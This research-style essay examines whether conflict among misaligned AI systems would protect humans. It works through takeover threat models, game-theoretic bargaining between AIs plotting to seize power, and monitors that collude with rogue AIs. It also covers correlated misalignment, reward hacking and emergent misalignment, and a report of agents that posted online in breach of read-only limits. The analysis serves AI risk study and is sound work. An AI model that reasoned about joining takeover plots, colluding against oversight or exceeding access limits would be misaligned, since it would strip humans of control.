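# Why expected conflict among misaligned AI systems may not protect humans

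## The argument that rivalry among AIs protects humans

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend and would reject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, lists two of the usual explanations for how such goals arise. In reward hacking, a system learns to score well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. In goal misgeneralisation, a goal that fitted the training situation turns out to be wrong elsewhere. According to one comment in the study, even a system that merely simulates language can act outside human intention and cause harm. That is enough to count as pursuing a goal, whether or not the system has an inner life.

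Takeover means the lasting loss of human control over the future to one or more AI systems. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives the standard reason for connecting it with misalignment: an AI that dominates humanity can pursue almost any goal without interference, so AIs with very different aims would all have a reason to seek power first. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Its critics include Thorstad (2026), who examines the leading defences of the idea in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and finds none strong enough to support the fear of takeover.

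Some argue that even if misaligned AIs would seek power, humans are safer than they look because those AIs would oppose or betray one another and so would never form a coalition.

A coalition here is a set of AIs that act together towards a shared end, whether by explicit agreement or by anticipating one another. A modest example appears in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), which describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents, identifying themselves as OpenAI's, left on an obscure German wiki. The agents were supposed to read the internet but not write on it, yet they found a way to post and used the wiki to help one another with their task. The episode shows that AIs can start working together without a human telling them to, but it is poor evidence about AIs whose goals clash, because these agents apparently came from one developer and wanted the same thing.

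### The reassurance at its strongest

Suppose five companies each have an AI of similar strength, misaligned in its own way. Together the AIs could push humans aside, but they would then have to divide the world among themselves, and the strongest would have good reason to turn on the weakest. The weakest can foresee this, so it would do better to report the plot to humans, who can offer something in return. The other four can work that out too, so none of them dares to propose the plot in the first place. This works even if the AIs have no goodwill towards people, as long as they trust one another less than they trust humans.

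That story rests on four assumptions:

1. AIs that are misaligned with humans are also misaligned with one another, and some will side with humans.
2. If the AIs form no coalition, humans keep control.
3. Foreseen betrayal and shifting power will block a coalition, as they block deals between states.
4. Humans can profit from the rivalry.

Proponents tend to defend one or two of these and take the rest for granted.

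### Many AIs, none of them dominant

Rivalry among AIs requires several of roughly equal strength. In August 2025, David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, thought the field was developing in that direction. In a post covered in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he pointed to five major American companies competing on the most advanced models, though he allowed that this could change. But Sacks was describing companies and their products, and five competing companies could still produce five AIs that none of them controls.

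Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI and economics, gives a more developed version of the argument. He disputes the story in which an AI hides its real goals while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AIs may have values unlike those of humans and reasons to lie about them, but he doubts that any single AI or unified group will become strong enough to strike. As evidence, he points to how wealth is divided among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses. These distributions are very unequal, but one party rarely holds more than about 80 percent of the total. Barnett expects a world of AIs to look much the same.

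Barnett's other argument applies even if a takeover is feasible. An AI that wants resources can fight for them, or it can trade, compromise and get rich within a system of law. Fighting wastes resources and risks defeat. If humans were weak enough for AIs to beat easily, they would pose little threat, and the AIs would gain little by beating them. Barnett also expects the AIs' legal system to develop from today's, which would leave humans with property and rights even after they had become the weaker party. He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at maybe 10 percent, and thought it significantly more likely in the very long run.

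One reader of Barnett's outline asked why its list of comparisons left out biological species, among which power is far more unequal than among businesses. The reader also observed that the waste of war matters only relative to what the winner gains, so an AI that could go on to build on an astronomical scale might consider 50 years of repairs on Earth negligible. The reader's other objection was that a system of law tends to last as long as the parties with the weapons want it to.

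The preference for trade that Barnett predicts also depends on what the law lets AIs do. Salib and Goldstein (2026) model relations between humans and AIs under today's law and find a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property. Barnett likewise suggests giving AIs legal rights to keep them from uniting around a shared grievance. The peaceful outcome therefore depends partly on someone enacting such a policy.

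Barnett's case is also hard to combine with the argument that disunity among AIs protects humans. If compromise is better than fighting, AIs have reason to compromise with one another too. Barnett expects humans to be safe because everyone can strike bargains and nobody gains much by breaking the system, whereas in the story of the five plotters, humans are safe because the AIs can't strike a bargain with one another. AIs might also bargain so well that they merge into a single power. Barnett's answer is that the ability to coordinate should grow gradually, so people would see the concentration coming and could pull back. That warning would help only if people had an effective response and used it.

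The bargaining model of war, which holds that rational parties fight only when something stops them from reaching or keeping a deal, can also support a more pessimistic forecast. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies the model to humans and AIs and concludes that they are especially likely to fail to reach or keep deals with each other. The paper grew partly out of an exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai.

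### Natural enemies, and how to use them

A blunter argument on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, is that misaligned AIs are natural enemies. On this view, a misaligned AI is almost by definition a selfish power-seeker with some random long-term goal, so two of them would want the same resources for different ends. Partly aligned AIs, however, share some regard for humans and can unite around it. The proponent compares this to the Second World War, arguing that the Allies had democracy in common, while Germany and Japan were partners of necessity who would almost certainly have fought each other had they won.

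In this example, Germany and Japan did ally, and the prospect of a later conflict between them did not help the countries they had already overrun. The forum argument explicitly includes the possibility that misaligned AIs might form a similar counter-coalition. Human safety would then depend on which side is stronger, and on whether there are enough partly aligned AIs to form a side at all.

The argument also depends on the goals being random. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to people who hope for a balance of power among AIs. Amodei says that developers across the industry share training methods, and that those methods may fail in a correlated way.

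The science fiction writer David Brin proposes that humans use rivalry among AIs to keep them accountable. In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, Brin (2026) suggests that AIs could hold each other in check by competing, as lawyers, businesses and scientists do. Brin's essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* argues that humans will soon be too slow to catch an AI that cheats, so other AIs must do it, with competition and whistle-blowing to keep them at it. But while the forum argument treats AIs as natural enemies, Brin thinks people have to create the rivalry. Competitive games need rules and referees, and the top AIs first need incentives to become separate individuals, or rivalry among them is not possible, as Brin argued in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI* (2023).

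The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* expresses a similar hope that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises an objection that also applies to Brin's argument. AIs might check one another in their own dealings and still act towards humans as a single unchecked government. Many human institutions have kept the peace among their members at the expense of outsiders.

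Rival AIs would need a reason to bid for human favour. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines this formally, starting with humans in a strong position and weakening it in stages. At first, humans can credibly punish a superintelligent AI. Then they can't, but the AI still has to compete with rivals for what humans produce. Finally the rivals disappear too, and in the bleakest case the AI has no long-term stake in humanity's future. The stage with rivals comes closest to modelling the fourth assumption, but it requires human output to be worth competing for.

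A last group of optimists thinks clashing goals seldom end in destruction anyway. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* surveys relations between species and between human groups, and finds that cooperation, avoidance and indifference are far more common than eradication. For example, Ethiopian wolves roam among gelada monkeys and leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. The essay argues that greater ability would not change the odds, since it makes humans easier to avoid as well as easier to destroy. However, the tally includes many sea creatures from which humans have never wanted anything. The rainforest species that the essay also mentions lived on land people had a use for, and they did much worse.

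### Three ways for humans to lose control

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a distinction that helps in judging how much of the danger distrust among AIs would remove. In the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith asks how many AIs have to "go rogue" before humans lose control, and whether those AIs work together. Going rogue here means seeking or keeping power in ways nobody intended.

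In unilateral power-seeking, a single AI could take over on its own. This is the classic fear of an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. Carlsmith finds this scenario disturbingly plausible if AI capabilities increase very quickly, but not at all obvious. The first superintelligent AI would arrive in a world already full of somewhat weaker AIs, and people could already be using many of them for security and monitoring.

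In coordinated power-seeking, several AIs work together. In Carlsmith's example, an AI that is supposed to monitor another recognises that the other is trying to seize power and approves its behaviour anyway. The two need not have communicated, as long as each correctly anticipated what the other would do.

In uncoordinated power-seeking, the unfamiliar case, several AIs escape human control without helping one another or expecting help. For example, company A's best model might go rogue, and people might turn to company B's best model to help stop it. Company B's model might then go rogue too, for its own reasons.

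Carlsmith acknowledges that any scenario with several AIs needs more explanation than a scenario with one. All the relevant AIs have to be misaligned. If they coordinate, one also has to explain how they do it, why it benefits them, and why they work with each other rather than with a group of humans who would end up with a real share of the power. Carlsmith compares this to asking why a large group of people doesn't get together to steal Bob's stuff. Ethics and the law are part of the answer, but so are the difficulty of organising, the small share each person would get, and the lack of a clear reason to target Bob in particular.

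For example, suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of taking over alone, and could instead join four equals in a plot with a 60 percent chance of success. With an equal share, it would gain 12 percent of the whole on average by joining, compared with 10 percent by acting alone. A modest risk of betrayal would erase that difference. If its chance alone were only 1 percent, the plot would look far better.

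Uncoordinated power-seeking depends instead on timing. The AIs must all go rogue within some window, because a long delay gives humans time to catch and correct one before the next starts. Their attempts could coincide by chance, but a war or a natural disaster could also make a grab for power more promising for many AIs at once. The first AI to try could prompt others to follow, either by throwing human defences into disorder or because the others fear they will be worse off once humans have caught it. Some might even join in for a share of the spoils, which, as Carlsmith notes, starts to blur the line with coordination.

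Distrust among AIs impedes only one of these routes, the one in which AIs must coordinate, because it makes a deal harder to reach and less attractive to join. An AI that can win alone doesn't need other AIs' trust. The even spread of power that Barnett expects would help against such an AI, but it would help just as much if all the AIs trusted each other. Distrust also doesn't help in the uncoordinated case, where the AIs don't need a deal. Company B's model may want company A's to fail, but the people at both companies have still lost control of their AIs. The reassurance therefore depends on the assumption that humans keep control as long as no coalition forms, which is the assumption its proponents argue for least.

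Carlsmith thinks people might well avoid a world in which one AI can take over by itself. But that optimism depends on other powerful AIs acting as a check, which leaves humans vulnerable both to those AIs coordinating and to each of them acting independently.

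## Why AIs might fail to agree on dividing power

The expectation that misaligned AIs would betray one another draws on a theory about states. War is destructive, so two governments that can foresee how a war would end have a reason to agree on that outcome beforehand. To explain why wars still happen, James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set aside two familiar explanations, that leaders are irrational and that they leave soldiers and citizens to suffer the harm, and asked why two rational governments might still fight. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several of the causes Fearon identified to a single mechanism. Writers on AI have since borrowed the framework. For example, the textbook chapter *Conflict*, from AI Safety Book, lists shifts in power, poor information and indivisible stakes as possible causes of conflict between AI agents.

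### The deals that beat fighting

Suppose A and B, which could be two states or two AIs, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, in the same units as the prize. On average, A gets p − a from a war and B gets 1 − p − b.

If they settle instead, A takes a share x and B takes the rest. A prefers this to war if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, meaning x is less than p + b. Both therefore prefer any x between p − a and p + b to fighting, and this interval is called the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total value lost by fighting, so the range exists whenever fighting destroys any value.

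With p = 0.6, a = 0.1 and b = 0.15, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 of the prize leaves both better off. They may haggle over the exact split, but neither gains by letting the talks fail.

Fearon used this result to argue that several standard explanations of war are incomplete. Two of these are that no world government stops states from attacking, and that a state expects to gain more from a war than it loses. A state in that position could still use the threat of war to get a better deal and avoid the losses of fighting. The same objection applies to the claim that misaligned AIs are natural enemies. AIs that want the same resources have something to bargain over, but that doesn't explain why they would fail to reach a bargain.

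However, the model's costs are relative to the prize. Two AIs dividing the entire future might value their losses from even a ruinous war at only 0.001 each. With p = 0.6, the bargaining range would run from 0.599 to 0.601. Deals that beat fighting would still exist, but a very small disagreement about the odds would be enough to keep the AIs from recognizing them.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

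Private information, which is what one party knows about its own strength or resolve and others do not, can make both sides too optimistic. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.6, while B thinks B would win with probability 0.7. After subtracting the same costs as before, A won't accept less than 0.5, and B won't accept less than 0.55. Those demands add up to 1.05, which is more than the total of 1 they have to divide.

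Two rational parties who disagree about how a war between them would go should realise that they can't both be right, and they could share what they know. Fearon therefore argued that ignorance alone doesn't explain war. Something must also stop the parties from sharing their information, and he identified this as the incentive to bluff.

Suppose, for example, that A and B agree that A would win a war with probability 0.6, but A doesn't know whether war would cost B 0.05 or 0.25 and considers each equally likely. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If A demands 0.65, B accepts in both cases. If A demands 0.85, B accepts only if its cost of war is 0.25. The larger demand gives A 0.85 half the time and 0.5, its expected return from war after its own costs, the other half, for an average of 0.675. That is slightly better than a certain 0.65, so A makes the larger demand and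 runs a 50 percent risk of war.

B would like to warn A that it is willing to fight. But an opponent with more to lose from fighting would give the same warning, because it would also get a better offer if A believed it. A therefore learns nothing from the warning. Fearon proved that when announcements require no sacrifice, they change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, as long as A doesn't pick its demand at random. A signal is informative only if it requires a sacrifice that a less determined party might be unwilling to make. States mobilise troops or sign alliances for this reason, but the signals that best prove a readiness to fight often make a fight more likely.

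Sometimes a party can't prove its strength without weakening its position. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russia's forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed these advantages, and a convincing explanation of the Japanese war plan would have helped Russia counter it. An AI that had found a way into a rival's servers would have a similar problem. It could use the discovery to demand a larger share of power, but proving that it had access would let the rival fix the flaw.

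None of this makes war certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. So the theory can explain how a coalition of AIs might break down, but it doesn't give the probability of a breakdown.

Powell also thought that private information explains some wars poorly. After a few years of civil war, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Britain went to war in 1939 after it became more certain of what Hitler wanted and decided it couldn't accept those aims. In cases like these, better information doesn't produce a deal, so something else must be preventing one.

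### Promises that a stronger partner would break

In a commitment problem, a deal would benefit all parties, but at least one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. In Fearon's simplest example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. Repeated dealings often help people learn to cooperate, but they cannot help here because the first betrayal kills the victim.

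The advantage of striking first can have the same effect on the two AIs. Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 if it attacked first, but only 0.4 if B did. With the same costs as before, A needs at least 0.7 of the prize to prefer peace to a surprise attack, and B needs at least 0.45. No division satisfies both. Both AIs would prefer some peaceful divisions to a war, but under each of them, at least one AI would do better by attacking without warning. Fearon doubted that such extreme cases were common. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently believed strongly in striking first, he didn't find them reasoning this way. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other obstacles harder to overcome.

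He considered preventive war more important. It can result from a power shift, an expected change in relative strength that gives the declining party a reason to fight early. Suppose two AIs, A and B, have to divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A would win a war with probability 0.8 now but only 0.2 later, because B is improving faster. The winner of a war now would take the whole prize in both periods. War reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1.

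If A fights now, it gets 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 on average. To prevent the war, B can give A the whole first prize, which is worth 1. But B could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting in the second period, so A has no reason to believe a promise that would leave B with less. A can therefore count on at most 0.3 later. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to A, less than the 1.5 from fighting, so A fights.

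| Outcome | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Best peace for A without binding promises | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Binding promise to split 0.8 to 0.2 in both periods | 1.6 | 0.4 |

A binding promise would leave both AIs better off than war, but it would require B to accept 0.2 in the second period, even though B could then get 0.7 by fighting. The estimate of 1.3 for A's payoff from peace is also generous. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising party, here B, makes the demands and leaves the other side just enough to deter a war. A would then get 0.1 in the second period, for a total of 1.1.

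A smaller shift would not cause a war. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, B could credibly leave it 0.6 in the second period, and peace would be worth 1.6 to A. A fights only if its chance falls below 0.4. Even with the original odds, A would prefer to settle if each side lost more than 0.2 by fighting.

Powell expressed this as a general rule that war follows if power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus in a single period. The surplus is everything there is to divide minus what both sides could get by fighting now. In the example, the two prizes are worth 2 in total and war now would give the AIs 1.5 and 0.3, so the surplus is 0.2. If B waits one period, the amount it can secure by fighting rises from 0.3 to 0.7. This increase of 0.4 exceeds the surplus, so war follows. A slow shift is less dangerous because the rising side can compensate the other for each small loss as it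 happens.

Fearon stressed that the declining party fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, once its rival could dictate terms. The AIs in the example could therefore fight even if B isn't planning an attack, and even though neither has misjudged the other or hidden anything.

History offers some support for this. Fearon quoted the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent such a shift in power. But the evidence from 1914 is less clear. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, yet they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concluded that this fear made them more willing to risk war, but that it would be hard to argue that fear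 alone caused the war.

A rising party that wants to avoid being attacked can try to reduce the shift in power. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains as compensation, and an AI could in principle hand over some of its computing power. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers whether AIs could instead build a successor agent, a new AI designed to carry out the agreed deal, but warns that early AIs might lack the time or ability. Clifton also points out that the ability to make binding commitments can be dangerous. If two AIs each commit to demanding 60 percent before learning what the other has done, they will end up in a fight that neither can call off.

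Powell described another commitment problem, which can arise even if the balance of power is steady. Peace may require both sides to stay armed, which uses up resources every year. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union had to continue indefinitely, it could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Suppose two AIs each had to spend 15 percent of the world's resources on guarding against the other, while a war would permanently destroy 20 percent of those resources and leave the winner free to disarm. Peace would then waste 30 percent of the resources each year, compared with 20 percent after a war. If both AIs cared about the distant future almost as much as the present, at least one of them would prefer to fight. They would do better still if they both disarmed, but each would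 then have to trust the other not to rearm.

### Prizes that are hard to split

So far the parties could divide the prize however they liked, but some stakes seem to be all or nothing. Only one prince could sit on the throne of Spain, for instance, and two AIs might both want final control of the same weapons. If war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, and every possible settlement gives everything to one of them, whoever gets nothing would rather fight.

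Fearon accepted that this could cause a war in theory but doubted that it often did in practice. Parties can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another. They can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts.

Powell went further and argued that the problem of indivisible stakes is really a commitment problem. A war is already a kind of lottery, but one that harms both sides. Suppose A and B instead held a draw that gave A a 60 percent chance of getting the whole prize. The draw would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both would prefer it to a war with the same odds. But if B lost the draw, it would have nothing, while fighting would still be worth 0.25 to it. Unless something forces B to accept the result, A can expect a war even after winning the draw. Powell compared this to arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of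 a court case only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

Other prizes are easy to split but dangerous to hand over, because they are a source of power. Before the Winter War of 1939, Stalin wanted Finland to give up some small islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they didn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more. Much of what AIs would have to divide is like this. If one AI gives another a data centre to keep the peace, the recipient can use it to become stronger and then demand more.

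This doesn't always lead to war. In a later model that Powell discusses, Fearon found that the parties never fight if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. The weaker side keeps conceding, and at every step it is no worse off than if it had fought. For bargaining to break down, some concession has to change the odds abruptly, as losing a mountain pass might. How large the jump must be depends on who makes the offers and who is dissatisfied. In one of Powell's versions of the model, in which the dissatisfied side has no bargaining power and war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the chance of victory has to jump by at least 25 percentage points. For AIs, such a concession might be giving up the only factory that can make the most advanced chips.

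### What each partner in a takeover would foresee

Now suppose that A and B are planning to take control from humans together. They need each other only until the plot succeeds, and after that no human court or government will be left to enforce their agreement. Each therefore has to consider in advance which of them will be stronger after the takeover. The balance of power could change a great deal, because one AI might end up with more of the hardware or be better at improving itself.

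Suppose two AIs, A and B, are considering a takeover plot with a 60 percent chance of success. Success is worth 1 in total, and failure leaves both with nothing. Staying out of the plot is worth 0.2 to A. B proposes an equal split. If A could rely on that promise, joining would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and A would join. But suppose A expects that after the takeover it would have only a 20 percent chance of winning a war against B, and that such a war would reduce each AI's payoff by 0.1. A could then expect a share of between 0.1 and 0.3 if the plot succeeded, whatever B had promised. Joining is therefore worth between 0.06 and 0.18 to A, which is less than the 0.2 from staying out, so A refuses.

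Besides refusing, A might pretend to join and then warn humans, or hold back resources for the later contest with B. It might also attack B while A is still stronger, as in the two-period example. B can foresee all of this and, like the five plotters, may never propose the plot.

However, by the same arithmetic, A would join the plot despite expecting B to cheat it if staying out were worth only 0.05 to A, for example because humans were about to shut it down. What humans can offer A therefore matters as much as how little A trusts B. A power shift could undermine humans' promises too, as *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds in a model of humans and an AI that grows stronger.

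The plot could also survive if neither AI knew which of them would fall behind, because expected betrayal deters a plot most when one partner can see that it will lose. Suppose each thought it equally likely that its chance of winning a later war would be 0.8 or 0.2. Each would then expect half the prize on average, so joining would again be worth 0.3. Overconfidence would make the plot even more attractive. If both AIs privately expected to be the stronger one, each would count on at least 0.7 of the prize, and joining would be worth at least 0.42. That disagreement could easily lead to a war between them after the takeover, but it would make both more willing to join the plot beforehand.

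The model also doesn't establish whether the fight would come before or after humans lost control. It implies only that A would want to attack before B overtook it.

All of these results depend on simplifying assumptions. The basic models have two rational parties, neither of which enjoys fighting or gambling for its own sake. They also assume that each party has one set of interests and one decision-maker. Powell relaxed this last assumption in a separate model of a state with two factions. The ruling faction may choose to fight if winning would improve its chances of staying in power, even when the state as a whole would do better to settle.

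The parties' preferences are also fixed, so making a deal doesn't lead A or B to adopt the other's goals. Finally, the models of commitment problems assume that no outside enforcer can punish a party for breaking its word. Fearon's two gunslingers, for example, could have made and kept a peace agreement if there had been an effective sheriff to enforce it.

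## How AIs can be misaligned together without any agreement

AIs may fail to reach a deal if they hide their strength, break promises or want a prize they can't divide, but they need a deal only if they mean to take over together. Humans could also lose control of several AIs that never agreed on anything. How likely that is depends on the first assumption behind the argument that disunity among AIs protects humans. This assumption combines two claims. The first is that AIs misaligned with humans are also misaligned with one another, and the second is that some AIs will side with humans. The second claim doesn't follow from the first.

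Suppose five companies train their AIs by rewarding high scores, and each AI ends up caring only about its own score. The AIs would be rivals, because each would want the world's resources for a different purpose. They would also all be misaligned for the same reason, so humans would not find a trustworthy AI among the five.

AIs can be misaligned at the same time without having the same goals or acting at the same time. Uncoordinated power-seeking, where several AIs escape human control without helping one another, requires them to be misaligned together and to act within the same period, but not to want the same things. Showing that misaligned AIs would have clashing goals is therefore no evidence that their failures are independent.

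### Five AIs and one shared flaw

Suppose each of the five AIs has a 20 percent chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, the probability that all five are misaligned is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03 percent. Humans could then be almost certain that at least one AI is aligned.

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a flaw in something all five companies use, such as a training method, and that this flaw would make all five AIs misaligned. Let q be the chance that each AI independently becomes misaligned when the shared flaw is absent. Each AI's total risk stays at 20 percent if 0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2, so q is 1/9, or about 11 percent. The probability that all five are misaligned is now 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵, or just over 10 percent. That is about 300 times the earlier figure, although the risk for each AI is unchanged.

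| Outcome | Independent failures | Possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No AI is misaligned | 33% | 50% |
| At least three are misaligned | 5.8% | 11% |
| All five are misaligned | 0.03% | 10% |
| Company B's AI is misaligned, given that company A's is | 20% | 56% |

This is correlated misalignment, in which several AIs are more likely to be misaligned together than if their failures were independent, because they share causes. On average, one AI in five is misaligned in both columns, but the shared flaw concentrates the failures in fewer cases, so the chance that nothing goes wrong rises from 33 to 50 percent. The right-hand column is therefore better if a single misaligned AI could take over alone, but worse if people are counting on the other AIs to contain it. In that column, if company A's AI goes rogue and people turn to company B's for help, B's AI is more likely than not to be misaligned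 too.

The 10 percent chance of a shared flaw is invented, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If the chance were 1 percent, all five AIs would be misaligned about 1 percent of the time, still 32 times as often as if their failures were independent. The chance that all five are misaligned can't be lower than the chance of a flaw that misaligns all of them.

Making each AI safer may therefore not make the group much safer. If the companies removed every individual flaw but missed the shared one, each AI's risk would halve to 10 percent, but the chance of all five failing would not change. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, assumes that AI errors in general follow this pattern, with individual errors disappearing faster than common ones as models improve, so that common errors make up a growing share of those that remain.

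### What the AIs have in common

Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. If one copy is misaligned, the others therefore probably are too. Carlsmith expects copies to be highly correlated in their alignment. He also thinks some correlation plausibly persists between differently fine-tuned versions of a model, between generations, and between models that different companies trained with similar techniques.

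Companies also train their models on much of the same text. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict this text, which includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about AIs that deceive their developers. Some researchers suspect that models learn from this material how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by building four small models that differed only in their training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added millions of synthetic documents to ordinary text, making up about 1 percent of the total. These documents showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two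 possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own.

The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Filtering reduced this to 31 percent, the stories of bad AIs raised it to 51 percent, and the stories of good AIs cut it to 9 percent. On questions drawn from sources the synthetic documents hadn't covered, the good stories lowered the rate from 40 to 6 percent, while the bad stories made no difference.

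Commercial models go through further training before release, and Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same simplified version. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about good AIs. But the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs behaved better than the ordinary one, possibly because early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to train away. Adding the bad stories late in pretraining did produce a lasting increase in misaligned behaviour.

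Training on the same text can therefore shift several models' behaviour in the same direction, as the common-cause calculation requires. The experiment doesn't show how strong this effect is in a large modern model. The four models had 6.9 billion parameters each, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two printed options is very different from pursuing a goal for months. The effect may also vary with what a model is learning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an artificial setting in which researchers varied the proportion of misaligned examples in pretraining and then trained models to misbehave on one narrow task. The proportion had little effect on how far the misbehaviour spread to other tasks when the narrow task was easy, but for a hard task, a measure of that spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

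Training after pretraining could also give models shared flaws. In emergent misalignment, training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated areas. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found this can happen under realistic conditions when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks. Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. The researchers could prevent the wider misalignment by breaking the association between cheating and being bad. Several companies could each get this problem independently if their training tasks reward cheating.

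Models can also pick up misalignment from text that other models write. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment with a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. When the original GPT-4.1 was trained on the misaligned version's descriptions of itself, it became misaligned too, at a slightly higher rate than that version and mainly when acting as an agent. Training on the original model's own self-descriptions had no similar effect. Both versions came from the same base model, so the experiment doesn't establish that misalignment would pass as readily between models from different companies. But those models do sometimes learn from one another's output, and *Three Ceilings* cites research that gives this as one reason they resemble each other, along with shared pretraining data and shared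 alignment methods.

### Safety methods with the same weak points

Companies try to catch these problems by combining several safety techniques, so that one works where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out how much this depends on the techniques failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10 percent of the time if they always failed together.

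To find out which is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques take few extra resources to add to current training: having people rate a model's answers, having another AI rate them, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that the same five conditions could defeat all three. For example, each could fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, if checking an answer were about as hard as producing it, or if good behaviour in training didn't carry over to new situations. The two that use AI supervision are also vulnerable to collusion between AIs.

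Other approaches have different weak points but are less practical. For instance, "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It avoids most of the seven conditions, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong incentive not to use it. Competition therefore pushes companies towards the same practical methods, which leaves them with the same gaps.

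The comparison rests on argument rather than experiments, and its conclusions are tentative. It also compares techniques, not companies. Still, if five companies all rely on the cheap techniques, a single fact about AI, such as early deception being common, could make the safety work of all five fail at once.

### Models from different companies make similar mistakes

If shared causes matter, models built by different companies should resemble each other more than they would by chance. Researchers have measured this resemblance mostly with exam questions, because they can count the wrong answers.

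*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, 71 models did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if each had picked a wrong option at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. An outsider who counted those two models as separate safeguards could be badly mistaken.

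The same researchers also simulated employers who used language models to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter of their lists. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but the result shows how 20 employers can reject the same people without communicating with each other.

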